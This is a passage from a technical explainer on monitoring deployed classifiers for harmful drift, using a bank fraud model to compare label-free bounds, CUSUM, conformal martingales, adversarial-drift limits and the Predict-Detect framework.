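3. The selected high errors are all the selected inputs minus the false selections, which have low errors: P̄ₜ(S = 1, E > q) = P̄ₜ(S = 1) − P̄ₜ(S = 1, E ≤ q).
4. If false selections have not become more common than in the reference data, their old rate can replace the unknown new one: P̄ₜ(E > q) ≥ P̄ₜ(S = 1) − P₀(S = 1, E ≤ q).

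The condition in the last step is Assumption 4.1 of the paper. The operator can estimate both remaining terms, the first by counting selections in the stream and the second from labelled reference data. Subtracting a margin for sampling error from each estimate gives a lower bound that holds at all times. The alarm goes off when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the reference rate of high errors plus a tolerance. If the assumption holds, the lifetime false alarm rate stays below the chosen level.

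### What the bound can miss

For the fraud model, a high error is a wrong prediction. Suppose the model makes 70 errors on an ordinary day, and the selector picks 50 payments, of which 40 are errors and 10 are false selections. The selector therefore misses 30 errors. The table compares this day with three others, leaving out the tolerance and the sampling margins.

| Kind of day | True errors | Payments selected | False selections | Lower bound (selected − 10) |
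|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 60 new frauds that look doubtful | 130 | 84 | 10 | 74 |
| 60 exact imitations of honest payments | 130 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 60 honest payments from an unusual new shop | 70 | 110 | 70 | 100 |

The alarm threshold is 70, the normal number of errors. The test barely detects the doubtful-looking frauds and cannot detect the imitations at all. The guarantee allows these misses because it only limits false alarms, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. On the last day, the assumption fails and the test raises a false alarm.

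The test is also insensitive because it compares a count that leaves out missed errors with one that includes them. The selected errors would have to rise from 40 to more than 70 before it could raise an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues propose a second test, which compares the lower bound with the normal number of selected errors, 40 in the example. This test is much more powerful, but its guarantee covers only the rate of selected errors. If 20 errors moved from the missed group to the selected group, the second test could raise an alarm even though the total would still be 70.

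Assumption 4.1 held in only about half of the shifts that Amoukou and colleagues examined. They consider the violations small, often less than 0.01. That may be small for image or income data, but 0.01 of the bank's stream is 100 payments a day, more than the 60 extra frauds the bank wants to detect. An operator could subtract the violation from the lower bound if they knew its size, but measuring it requires labels.

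### How well the selector works

Amoukou and colleagues report their main results for the second test, using data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health. They removed part of the training data, such as most cases with a high value of one feature, so that the model would do badly on those cases, and then gradually introduced such cases into the stream. Across thousands of these shifts, they measured power and the false discovery proportion, the share of alarms raised for harmless shifts.

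| Data | Detector | Power | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Selector | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Artificial shifts | Plug-in mean | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| US Census | Selector | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| US Census | Plug-in mean | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The first comparison somewhat overstates the selector's advantage. The study judged each detector against a version of itself that used the true errors. By that standard, about 41% of the shifts were harmful for the selector but only 17% for the plug-in method, so the plug-in method had many more chances to raise an alarm for a harmless shift. If the averages apply to all the shifts pooled together, the selector raised alarms on roughly 7% of harmless shifts and the plug-in method on roughly 9%, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.11 and 0.41.

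Amoukou and colleagues tested both methods on census data, using the same definition of harm. They trained a model in each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on other states and years. The selector's alarms were almost always right, but it missed just over half of the harmful shifts. The first test, which has the stronger guarantee, had an even lower false discovery proportion of 0.004 but missed considerably more of them.

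They also compared the selector with Detectron on batches of the health data. With 3,500 inputs, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts and the selector caught 67%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were for harmless shifts, against 2% of the selector's. This suggests that Detectron reacts to harmless changes, which its original tests did not cover. However, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 batches drawn entirely from before the shift. A correctly calibrated test would not raise so many false alarms, so something in the set-up may have put Detectron at a disadvantage.

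### Models that keep adapting

Some models keep learning from unlabelled data after deployment, which is called test-time adaptation. One method, TENT, adjusts the model to make its predictions on new inputs more confident. This can preserve accuracy when the inputs change, but it can also ruin the model. In the worst case, called collapse, the model assigns every input to the same class.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free bound to models that adapt at test time. The running risk becomes the average of the risks of successive models, each measured while it was in use. The method replaces the separate error estimator with the current model's own uncertainty, 1 minus its confidence, and selects the inputs where this exceeds a threshold. Because adaptation changes the model's typical confidence, the threshold is recomputed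 after every update from the current model's results on 1,000 labelled reference examples.

They also weaken the assumption by keeping the missed errors that Amoukou and colleagues dropped. On average since deployment, it requires

false selections now ≤ false selections in the reference data + missed errors now.

On a day when the fraud selector misses 30 errors, false selections could rise from 10 to 40 before the assumption failed. The new shop, with 70 false selections, would still violate it. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the number of errors equals the selections minus the false selections plus the missed errors. The assumption is then the lower bound rearranged, so it is as weak as possible, but accepting it means accepting the bound.

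Schirmer and colleagues tested several adaptation methods with a tolerance of five percentage points and a lifetime false alarm rate of up to 20%. On photographs with severe artificial noise, the alarm went off within 25 batches of 32 images for every method. It also detected the loss of accuracy on school portraits from later decades than the training data. It did not go off on unchanged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. The monitor also detected the collapse when they forced a model to fail by adapting it too fast, probably because a collapsed model also fails on the labelled reference examples, which lowers the threshold until the monitor selects nearly everything.

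The assumption held in almost all of these tests. The only lasting violation occurred under severe noise, when the original model was not adapted. Schirmer and colleagues explain that the assumption is harder to satisfy when the model is fixed, because the threshold is then fixed too. The fraud model is also fixed, so the favourable results may not apply to it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same monitor on a fixed image classifier while the noise gradually increased. The running risk crossed the permitted level at step 600. A monitor with one label per step raised an alarm at about step 800. The label-free monitor, with 15 unlabelled images per step, never raised an alarm during the experiment.

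### Why late changes take so long to detect

Like DDM, all these rules average over the whole past, so they are slow to detect a late change. Suppose the fraud model works normally for m payments, with an error rate of 0.7%, and then has an error rate of 1.3% for n payments. The running risk is

0.7% + 0.6% × n/(m + n).

With a tolerance of 0.3 points, the running risk crosses the permitted level of 1.0% only when the model has run for longer since failing than it ran before. If the model fails after a month, the running risk takes another month to cross that level, and if it fails after a year, another year. Sampling margins add to the delay. Labels don't solve this, because by the rule's definition the model has not degraded until the running risk crosses the permitted level.

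Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead, so that a single period above the limit counts as a violation. The gambler's wealth can still depend on earlier results, however. With the fixed bet used earlier, one ordinary day reduces $1 to about a thousandth of a cent. After an ordinary month, the gambler would need about 84 days at the higher error rate to get back to $1. Bets that shrink while the model is doing well reduce this loss.

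The cumulative sum method (CUSUM) removes it by topping the wealth back up to $1 whenever it falls below that. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, writes the rule as

Uₜ = Gₜ × max(1, Uₜ₋₁),

with an alarm when U reaches a threshold A. The Page-Hinkley test, which STUDD uses, follows the same principle.

The top-ups are free money, so the wealth will eventually reach any threshold even if the model never degrades. CUSUM therefore can't limit the lifetime false alarm rate. It guarantees an average run length instead, meaning that the average time to a false alarm is at least A items. In return, the delay no longer depends on how long the model worked well. For a new error rate r and a limit τ, it is roughly

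ln A / h, with h = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

For r = 1.3% and τ = 1%, h is about 0.000415. If the bank accepts one false alarm per million payments, or one every 100 days, detection takes about 33,000 payments. Cao proves that for large A, no rule that controls false alarms comparably well can detect the change substantially faster in the worst case, even if it has every label.

A detector can have a long average run length and still be very likely to raise a false alarm immediately. In Cao's example, a detector raises an alarm at the first item with 99% probability and otherwise runs a cautious test that lasts 100 million items on average, so its average run length is about a million. Cao therefore also requires the probability of a false alarm within the first m items to be at most m/A, and CUSUM meets this requirement. For the bank, this limits the probability of a false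 alarm on the first day to 1%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another way to forget the past, which is to start a new test at every item and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a lifetime false alarm rate of δ, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. Setting δ to 5% guarantees an average of only 20 items, so δ has to be tiny.

The bank could also start one test a day and give the test that begins on day k a share of the 5% proportional to 1/k². The total chance of a false alarm over the system's lifetime would still be at most 5%. A test that began after a year would need a wealth of about $4.4 million to raise an alarm, but wealth grows exponentially once the model is failing, so the higher threshold adds little delay. The table gives approximate figures for a model that fails after one good year, assuming immediate labels and a well-chosen bet.

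| Rule | Limit on false alarms | Payments until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Running risk | 5% over the system's lifetime | More than 3.65 million |
| CUSUM, A = 1 million | One per 100 days on average | 33,000 |
| New test each day | 5% over the system's lifetime | 37,000 |

The running average therefore causes the long delay, and an operator can avoid the delay without giving up lifetime control of false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) also treats harmful shift as a change-detection problem, and shows that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

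Schirmer and colleagues suggest controlling the average run length to speed up their label-free alarm. CUSUM could count selected payments instead of errors, but it would need the stronger assumption that false selections stay at or below their normal rate at every moment. Otherwise, a brief surge of harmless but unusual payments could set off the alarm, even though it might barely change a running average.

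### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales also use a gambler, but they test for any change in the data. Each new item gets a score for how normal it looks, and the score's rank among all scores so far is converted to a number between 0 and 1. If the order of the items carries no information, these numbers are independent and evenly spread. The gambler bets that low numbers will be too common, and the alarm goes off when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. If the data never change, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, but this guarantee does not cover alarms caused by harmless changes such as December shopping.

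Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this method with scores based on the true labels, which should have helped it respond to errors. The gambler's wealth was similar under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. When a harmful shift was present from the first item, the method did not detect it, because every item looked like the ones before. When 100 normal items came first, it detected the shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs. After a change raises the gambler's wealth, the wealth can fall again as the new data fill most of the record and start to look normal.

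## What changes when an adversary may be causing the drift?

Every detector that works without labels relies on some assumption about how the data change. If the change is accidental, the assumption may hold or fail only slightly, but an adversary has a reason to violate it and can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

### Three marks of adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, name three features that set adversarial drift apart from other concept drift:

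- It comes only from changes in the malicious class. Fraudsters alter their own payments, while honest customers carry on as before.
- It depends on the deployed model, because the adversary learns how the model behaves before trying to evade it.
- It aims to make that model fail, so it matters only if the model's performance drops.

The most distinctive feature of adversarial drift is that it depends on the model. Suppose two banks have the same customers, but one bank's model relies mainly on the amount of a payment and the other's on the hour. Fraud will shift towards inconspicuous amounts at the first bank and inconspicuous hours at the second, whereas December shopping will change both streams in the same way. Developers therefore have some control over which drifts can occur, as Sethi and Kantardzic point out. A new model may also redirect the fraud without ending it.

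A change confined to the malicious class is weaker evidence of an adversary. If the police arrest a gang, the mix of frauds changes while honest payments stay the same, but nobody has adapted to the model. Honest customers also change their habits while fraudsters change theirs, and an operator without labels sees both changes mixed together.

The three marks describe evasion and fit poisoning less well. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* deals with attackers who inject false data to simulate a drift. The false data may resemble either class. The model may stay accurate until the operator responds by retraining it on that data, in which case the retraining causes the damage.

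### What the adversary knows and can change

An adversary who knows nothing about the model can still cause drift that depends on it. If many fraudsters try different methods and only those whose payments go through continue, fraud will shift towards the methods the model misses.

Sethi and Kantardzic assume an adversary who can submit inputs and see the model's answers, as any customer can, but has no access to its internals. For card payments, the answer is whether the payment goes through. They argue that such an adversary needs no special knowledge of the field.

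A better-informed adversary also knows something about the detector, such as which features it compares, how long its windows are or how many false alarms the operator accepts. Sometimes a little of this knowledge is enough to evade detection. In the idealised setting of Hinder and colleagues, whether a cycle escapes a two-window detector depends only on the windows, so knowing the test statistic doesn't help the adversary. They caution that such hidden drifts may be numerically unstable, which probably makes them harder to sustain on a real stream.

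The adversary can change three things:

- Inputs. The need to make the attack worthwhile restricts this choice. A stolen card has to buy something of value, and malware still has to run.
- Their rate. The same number of frauds can arrive in a day or over a year.
- Later labels. Someone might dispute an honest payment, for example, and so create a false fraud label. An unsupervised detector doesn't use new labels to raise its alarm, but the operator may use them afterwards to check the alarm, retrain the model or reset the detector's thresholds.

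### Which assumptions an adversary has reason to break

| Detector family | Assumption at risk | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of inputs (KS, MMD, D3) | Harmful changes alter the inputs more than harmless ones do | Missed degradation, or a false alarm if someone injects odd but harmless inputs |
| Importance weighting | The rule linking inputs to labels stays the same | Missed degradation |
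| Label shift correction | Frauds look as they did before | Missed degradation, mistaken for a fall in fraud |
| Agreement of three views | The views err independently | Missed degradation |
| Confidence (MD3, ATC) | Errors come with low confidence | Missed degradation |
| Disagreement (STUDD, Detectron, D3M) | Harmful inputs fall where the models can differ | Missed degradation |
| Error estimator with a selector | Correctly handled inputs don't start to look error-prone | False alarm |
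| Any detector with a moving reference | Harm arrives faster than the reference changes | Missed degradation |

Most of the failures are missed degradation, because inputs that evade the model often evade the detector too. A fraudulent payment that the model passes with high confidence, for example, will usually also resemble honest payments. Sethi and Kantardzic criticize their own earlier method, MD3, arguing that an adversary who learns enough from the model's answers will avoid the margin, where the model is uncertain, so the number of inputs there doesn't rise.

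The same problem affects estimates of accuracy. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a common industry method that estimates accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities. The method works only while those probabilities match the real frequencies of the outcomes. Concept drift breaks that match, and the method then typically overestimates accuracy.

The error estimator is the main exception in the table. Amoukou and colleagues argue that a large rise in false selections would require a shift aimed at the rare inputs with low error but high estimated error. This is reassuring if the drift is accidental, but less so if someone wants to exhaust the operator with false alarms. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a fraudster who only wants to get past the detector doesn't need to break the assumption.

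Combining detectors helps if a fraudster's imitation is imperfect, because it then has to pass several tests at once. It doesn't help if the inputs stay the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested a combination of label-free signals on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift. The combination detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but missed changes in the labelling rule alone, as the theory guarantees.

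Detectors that use labels are harder for an adversary to defeat. The running-risk rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas stays valid even if an adversary chooses the changes, so the adversary would have to corrupt the labels or exploit their delay.

### When malicious inputs match honest ones

In the extreme case, the adversary learns enough about honest inputs to imitate them perfectly. Sethi and Kantardzic call this "data nullification". Malicious and honest inputs then overlap completely, so no classifier can separate them using the existing features, and retraining doesn't help.

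The 60 exact imitations in the supermarket example are of this kind. Each of the 1,000 evening supermarket payments has a 6% chance of being fraudulent, and nothing in the data distinguishes the frauds from the honest payments. The bank can pass them all and accept 60 frauds, or block them all and turn away 940 honest payments. If a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, blocking them all is cheaper, but the bank needs labels to learn that 6% of these payments are fraudulent.

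A new feature can make the frauds detectable again, until fraudsters learn to imitate honest payments on that feature too. For example, the bank might start recording whether a card has been used from the same device before. If 5% of honest payments and 90% of frauds come from a new device, about 50 evening supermarket payments a day come from new devices in the healthy world. In the degraded world about 101 do, 54 of them fraudulent. The increase is about seven times the normal daily variation, so a detector that monitors this count would probably raise an alarm on the first day.

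Sethi and Kantardzic would accept a model that is somewhat easier to evade if the evasion remained detectable. A model that uses every informative feature is harder to evade at first, but an adversary can learn more from its answers about what honest inputs look like.

### How much harm can stay hidden by being rare?

Short of perfect imitation, an adversary can stay hidden by acting rarely. Let P be the normal distribution of single payments and Q the distribution of the harmful ones. Their chi-squared distance is

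χ² = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x),

where the sum runs over all kinds of payment x. It is 0 if harmful payments have the same mix as normal ones. It is 1 if, for example, half of all normal payments are made in the evening and the harmful ones are all made then, but look normal in every other way.

Now suppose a fraction e of n independent payments comes from Q. The limit on every detector follows in four steps:

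1. A single payment in the attacked stream follows (1 − e)P + eQ. This differs from P by e(Q − P), so its chi-squared distance from P is e²χ².
2. Relative entropy measures the average evidence that one item provides about which of two distributions it came from. It is never larger than the chi-squared distance, so here it is at most e²χ² per payment.
3. Relative entropy adds up over independent items, which gives at most ne²χ² for the whole stream.
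4. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. Therefore

TV ≤ e × √(nχ²/2).

As before, no test's power can exceed its false alarm rate by more than this distance. If 200 payments in a million are harmful and χ² is 1, then e is 0.0002 and the limit is 0.0002 × √500,000, or about 0.14. After 100 days of payments, any test's power is therefore at most about 14 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

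The true figure is lower. *First and Second Order Asymptotics in Covert Communication* (Tahmasbi and Bloch, 2017) gives the exact constant for large n, which implies a distance of about 8 points in this example. With a 5% false alarm rate, the best test would have only about 7% power.

The limit stays at 14 points as long as e√n stays the same, so the number of harmful payments, en, can grow in proportion to √n.

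| Payments | Time at 10,000 a day | Harmful payments | Harmful payments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 day | 20 | 20 |
| 1 million | 100 days | 200 | 2 |
| 100 million | 27 years | 2,000 | 0.2 |

The total harm can grow without limit, but the harm per day has to shrink. Two extra frauds a day raise the error rate by only 0.02 percentage points, which few operators would count as degradation. Rarity alone can't hide the 60 extra frauds a day in the main example for long. With χ² still at 1 and a 5% false alarm rate, the best test would have about 15% power after one day, 48% after a week and 95% after a month. To keep 60 a day within the 14-point limit for 100 days, χ² would have to be about 0.001, so sustained degradation requires close imitation.

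The square-root law comes from research on hidden radio messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that a sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a noisy channel. If the sender tries to send more, then as n grows, either an observer is almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver can't read it reliably.

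For payments, the law depends on several conditions:

- Harmful payments must be of kinds that also occur normally. Otherwise χ² is infinite, and a single impossible payment gives the fraud away.
- They must differ from normal payments at least slightly. If Q equals P, no detector without labels can find them, and hidden harm can grow in proportion to n.
- Payments must be independent, with the harmful ones scattered at random. If they come in bursts or share a device, a detector has more evidence.
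- The normal mix must stay constant and the operator must know it. If the share of evening supermarket payments moves between 9% and 11% for harmless reasons, the detector has to tolerate that range. Sixty extra frauds a day could stay within it indefinitely, and hidden harm would again grow in proportion to n.
- The calculation fixes n in advance. On an endless stream, harm that kept pace with √n would leave evidence that slowly adds up, so it has to grow a little more slowly.

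A constant mix is the least realistic requirement for a bank. The square root describes what the best detector could achieve on a stable stream, but a real detector may let through much more.

### When the adversary knows the false alarm limit

Theorists have found a similar square root for detectors that check the stream continuously. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies a noisy signal whose average rises from 0 to μ at an unknown time. The operator uses CUSUM and requires the average time to a false alarm to be at least γ. The adversary knows γ and chooses μ based on it.

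If μ is fixed, the average delay grows only like ln γ, so the operator can make false alarms much rarer with little extra delay. If μ shrinks like 1/√γ or faster, the delay is of the same order as γ, so the operator waits about as long for a true alarm as for a false one. Ramtin and colleagues define the harm as μ times the delay. The table applies their formulas with γ set to one million.

| Size of change μ | Average delay | Total harm |
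|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.001 | 563,000 | 563 |
| 0.0001 | 937,000 | 94 |

Total harm is small for large changes, which the detector finds quickly, and for tiny changes, which do little harm per item. It peaks at about 770, for a change of about 0.0033. The peak grows like √γ because harm per item is proportional to the size of the change, while the evidence per item is proportional to its square. Halving a moderately small change therefore halves the harm per item but roughly quadruples the time to detection, so the total harm roughly doubles.

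This gives the operator a reason not to make false alarms too rare. If γ rises from one million to 100 million, the delay in detecting a fixed change of 0.1 grows only from 1,500 to about 2,400, but the maximum harm an informed adversary can do grows tenfold.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the result to items that arrive one at a time. The delay is of order γ if the relative entropy per item shrinks like 1/γ or faster. The paper confirms that the conditions of its proof hold for normal and exponential distributions. If harm is proportional to the square root of the relative entropy, the largest total harm is again of order √γ. This case fits rare fraud, where the relative entropy is roughly proportional to e².

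Both papers assume that the change happens once and then stays constant, and that CUSUM is tuned to the exact change the adversary makes. Real operators don't know that change, so practical detectors will probably do worse.

### Why an updated reference absorbs slow change

An adversary can also change the stream gradually. Suppose fraudsters add one fraudulent payment to the evening supermarket payments on the first day, two on the second, and so on up to 60 on day 60, then continue at 60 a day. By the end of day 60, they have made 1,830 extra payments.

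A detector that compares each week with the week before finds at most 49 extra payments. The difference between two ordinary weeks has a standard deviation of about 110, so this increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A detector that compares the last week of the rise with a fixed week from before the rise finds 399 extra payments, or 3.6 standard deviations. The first detector misses this larger increase because the weeks it uses as a reference come to include the fraud, which is then counted as normal.

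Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) give a more general example in *The Window Dilemma*, in which the average of a signal rises in steps from 0 to about 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that splits this period in the middle compares two averages only about 5 apart, because each half mixes earlier and later values. They conclude that the drift a detector reports depends partly on how it divides the data.

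A fixed reference does not absorb slow fraud, but it raises alarms for harmless changes. In December, a 10% rise in honest evening shopping would add 700 payments a week, more than the fraud added in any week. An operator who updates the reference to stop these alarms also lets it absorb slow fraud. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) describes the same trade-off for detectors that learn what is normal from the stream. If a detector uses all past data, each new item moves its estimate of normal less, which limits what an adversary can do but makes the detector adjust poorly to legitimate change.

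No window length can separate an attack from a seasonal change of the same size and speed. The operator can keep a fixed reference alongside a moving one and have someone investigate when only the fixed one differs from current data. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier removes regular seasonal changes, but the difference then includes a year of growth and new shops.

A model that keeps learning can hide a change in a similar way, even from a monitor with labels. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) tested CUSUM on the errors of an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that learn from each new label and replace outdated trees. At one alarm threshold, CUSUM missed 8% of changes that initially raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50. The forest recovered from the larger changes so quickly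 that the errors stopped before CUSUM had accumulated enough of them to raise an alarm. Missing such a change does little harm to accuracy, because the model has recovered, but the operator may never learn that someone attacked it.

### Does the operator need to know the cause?

One view is that the cause doesn't matter. Sixty extra errors a day cost the bank the same whether or not an adversary caused them. The operator has to respond either way, and waiting for an explanation would only prolong the harm. The detector can't identify the cause anyway, because it raises the same alarm for an attack and a non-adversarial change that produce the same inputs. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that operators often can't even verify that drift occurred, let alone explain it.

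The opposing view is that the right response to drift depends on its cause. Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy when customers have changed their habits, but if someone has poisoned those data, retraining makes the model learn from the poison. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* describes three ways poisoned data can cause harm. The operator may adapt a sound model to false data, adapt too slowly to a genuine change that the false data contradict, or spend a limited labelling budget on fake inputs that only look informative. But if the operator treats all new data as malicious, the model can't adapt to genuine change.

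Even without poisoning, retraining is riskier when labels are late. Frauds that nobody has reported yet may enter the new training data as honest payments. Because adversarial drift depends on the model, fraudsters may also adapt again after the update, so the improvement is likely to be temporary.

Knowing what kind of change occurred helps in choosing a response, but it doesn't reveal the cause, because real drift can come from customers or fraudsters. Real drift calls for retraining, whereas a change in inputs alone calls for reweighting or new data, and retraining in that case can waste labels and make the model's probabilities less reliable. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, points out that error-based detectors treat every alarm as real drift, while input-based detectors can report only a change in the inputs.

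The poisoning paper suggests that genuine drift should become more common over time, while attacks may be periodic and usually make up a small part of the data. These are working assumptions, and a patient adversary would violate the first. A new but harmless kind of payment can also be rare.

An experiment can provide stronger evidence by testing whether the drift depends on the model. The method in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern that assigns each region of the input space to a class, then swaps the classes after a set time. Drift with an outside cause, such as December shopping, wouldn't follow the pattern, so if inputs become more common wherever the pattern gives a particular prediction, and move when the pattern changes, the predictions are influencing the data.

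To run the test, a bank would have to approve some suspicious payments and block some ordinary ones, so it could use the test on only a small part of the stream. A positive result wouldn't prove fraud, because honest customers also respond to the model, for instance by making a smaller purchase after the bank declines a large one. It would still mean that the stream may change again once the bank deploys a new model.

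## Which detectors are designed to withstand an adversary?

Fraudsters can adapt only to what they learn about a model, so a bank can prepare by revealing less. In the supermarket example, the imitations were detectable because the fraudsters hadn't copied the feature that recorded whether a card had used the same device before. Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect framework reserves such features for detection before any attack occurs.

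### A second model that outsiders cannot query

Predict-Detect trains two models on separate sets of features. The prediction model makes the decisions, such as which payments to approve. The detection model classifies the same inputs, but the operator keeps its classifications secret and never acts on them. An adversary can test the system as often as they like and still learn only about the prediction model.

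Sethi and Kantardzic explain the idea with two features. Legitimate inputs have the values (1, 1) and malicious ones (0, 0). If the prediction model requires both features to be 1, an adversary can discover this and copy legitimate inputs exactly. If the model uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so testing it can't reveal that the second feature matters. An adversary who sends (1, 0) then gets past the prediction model, but a detection model that uses the second feature classifies the input as malicious, so the two models disagree.

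To divide a larger set of features, the framework ranks them by how well each one separates the classes and deals them out in turn, so that both models get some of the strong ones. It then tracks disagreement with the same kind of running average that MD3 uses for its margin:

Dₜ = λDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)dₜ, with λ = (N − 1)/N,

where dₜ is 1 if the two models give different answers and 0 otherwise. The alarm goes off when

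|Dₜ − D_ref| > θσ_ref.

The framework estimates the normal level of disagreement, D_ref, and its standard deviation, σ_ref, from the training data. It splits the data into ten parts, trains both models on nine of them, measures disagreement on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. After an alarm, it checks accuracy on a batch of newly labelled inputs before retraining, as MD3 does.

N should be about half the number of items in each of the ten parts, because a running average fluctuates about as much as a plain average of 2N items, and σ_ref depends on the size of the parts. Otherwise the threshold does not have its intended meaning. A bank that trains on a month of payments has parts of 30,000, so N should be about 15,000.

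Suppose the bank's two models normally disagree on 1% of payments, and θ is 3. If the detection model flags all 60 extra frauds each day, the average crosses the threshold after about 5,100 payments, or half a day. If it flags only 20, detection takes about three days. If it flags fewer than about 17, the average settles below the threshold and crosses it only by chance. Even if payments never changed, chance would cause a false alarm roughly every two months.

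### How well the hidden model works

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the framework on four datasets. One, the phishing data, describes 11,055 web pages, some of which are fakes meant to steal passwords. Each simulated stream had 20,000 items, half of them malicious. The adversary began testing the model at item 1,000 and attacked from item 10,000, using only inputs it was confident would pass. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream, averaged over ten runs.

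| Data | No response | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same split after retraining | Predict-Detect, new split | Error tracking with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Artificial data | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 95.7% |

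MD3 never raised an alarm, so it did no better than a system with no detector. Assuming the phishing model was about 95% accurate before the attack, its accuracy without retraining fell to about 43%, which is worse than guessing.

Predict-Detect detected the attack on all four datasets. On the phishing data, it used 2.5% of the labels with a new split and 4.2% with the old one. Each alarm requires 500 labels, so 2.5% corresponds to one alarm per run, and 4.2% means that most runs had a second. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute the extra labels to false alarms.

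In a longer phishing stream with five successive attacks, accuracy was 50.7% with no response and 62.4% with MD3, which raised two alarms. Predict-Detect reached 93.1% with the old split and 94.7% with a new one, compared with 95.7% for error tracking with all labels.

Sethi and Kantardzic built the adversary used to produce these results, and its design favours their framework. The adversary discards inputs on which models trained on different features disagree. MD3 looks for these inputs, so the adversary is well equipped to defeat it. Nothing in the simulation targets the detection model, and the adversary learns only from the prediction model's answers, which by construction contain no information about the hidden features.

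Real adversaries have other sources of information. Someone who copies a genuine login page copies the hidden features along with the visible ones, without needing to know which ones are hidden. Fraudsters who know how honest customers behave could do the same. If their payments match honest ones on every recorded feature, the two models' predictions agree as often as before, and Predict-Detect detects nothing.

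The high share of malicious inputs also made detection easier. When half the stream is malicious, a successful attack can change the disagreement rate by tens of percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 points in the fraud example. Sethi and Kantardzic also tested artificial streams in which only 5% of inputs were malicious, with the threshold lowered to 1.5 standard deviations. In those streams, the disagreements also helped choose which inputs to label. With 25 labels per alarm, the F1 score was 0.84 when up to half the labels went to inputs on which the models disagreed, compared with 0.66 when inputs were chosen at random. About 48% of the inputs labelled using disagreements were malicious, compared with 4% of those chosen at random.

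### What it costs to withhold features

The prediction model has to work without the hidden features even when nobody is attacking. To measure the effect, Sethi and Kantardzic split the features of five security datasets in two and recorded the accuracy achieved with the weaker half.

| Data | All features | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Phishing pages | 96.3% | 92.1% |
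| Spam | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| SpamAssassin emails | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Network intrusions | 98.1% | 97.1% |

Splitting the features barely raises the error rate on spam, because an email contains many words that each indicate its purpose. On the phishing pages, the split raises the error rate from 3.7% to 7.9%. This loss of accuracy probably also explains much of the gap between Predict-Detect and error tracking, which used all the features.

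Suppose that withholding features makes the bank miss 25 frauds on an ordinary day instead of 20. That adds 1,825 missed frauds a year. An attack that adds 60 missed frauds a day would reach that total in about 30 days, so the split reduces missed frauds overall only if it shortens undetected attacks by more than about 30 days a year in total. Fraud reports would probably reveal such an attack within weeks, so it is doubtful that the split is worthwhile unless the model can predict nearly as well without the hidden features.

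Hiding fewer features reduces the loss of accuracy. When the detection model had only 10% of the important features, accuracy on the phishing stream was a point or two higher, but the number of alarms rose from one to two, and to three on the digits. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest hiding 25% to 50%. The features should also not be so closely correlated that an adversary who copies one group also copies the other.

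Cryptographers often follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except a secret key. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that their design follows this principle because the adversary may know every feature the system records. The design still has to keep the importance of the hidden features secret. If that leaks, the adversary can imitate those features too.

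Ordinary use of the system can also reveal the hidden features. If the bank started blocking payments because the detection model flagged them, fraudsters could learn from the blocked payments. Re-splitting the features after an attack exposes some that were previously hidden, and an adversary who keeps records could piece together the whole set over several attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge this risk and advise against re-splitting where possible, although re-splitting usually gave better accuracy in their tests. Those tests treated each attack as a fresh start, so they don't show how quickly an adversary could learn the hidden features over repeated attacks.

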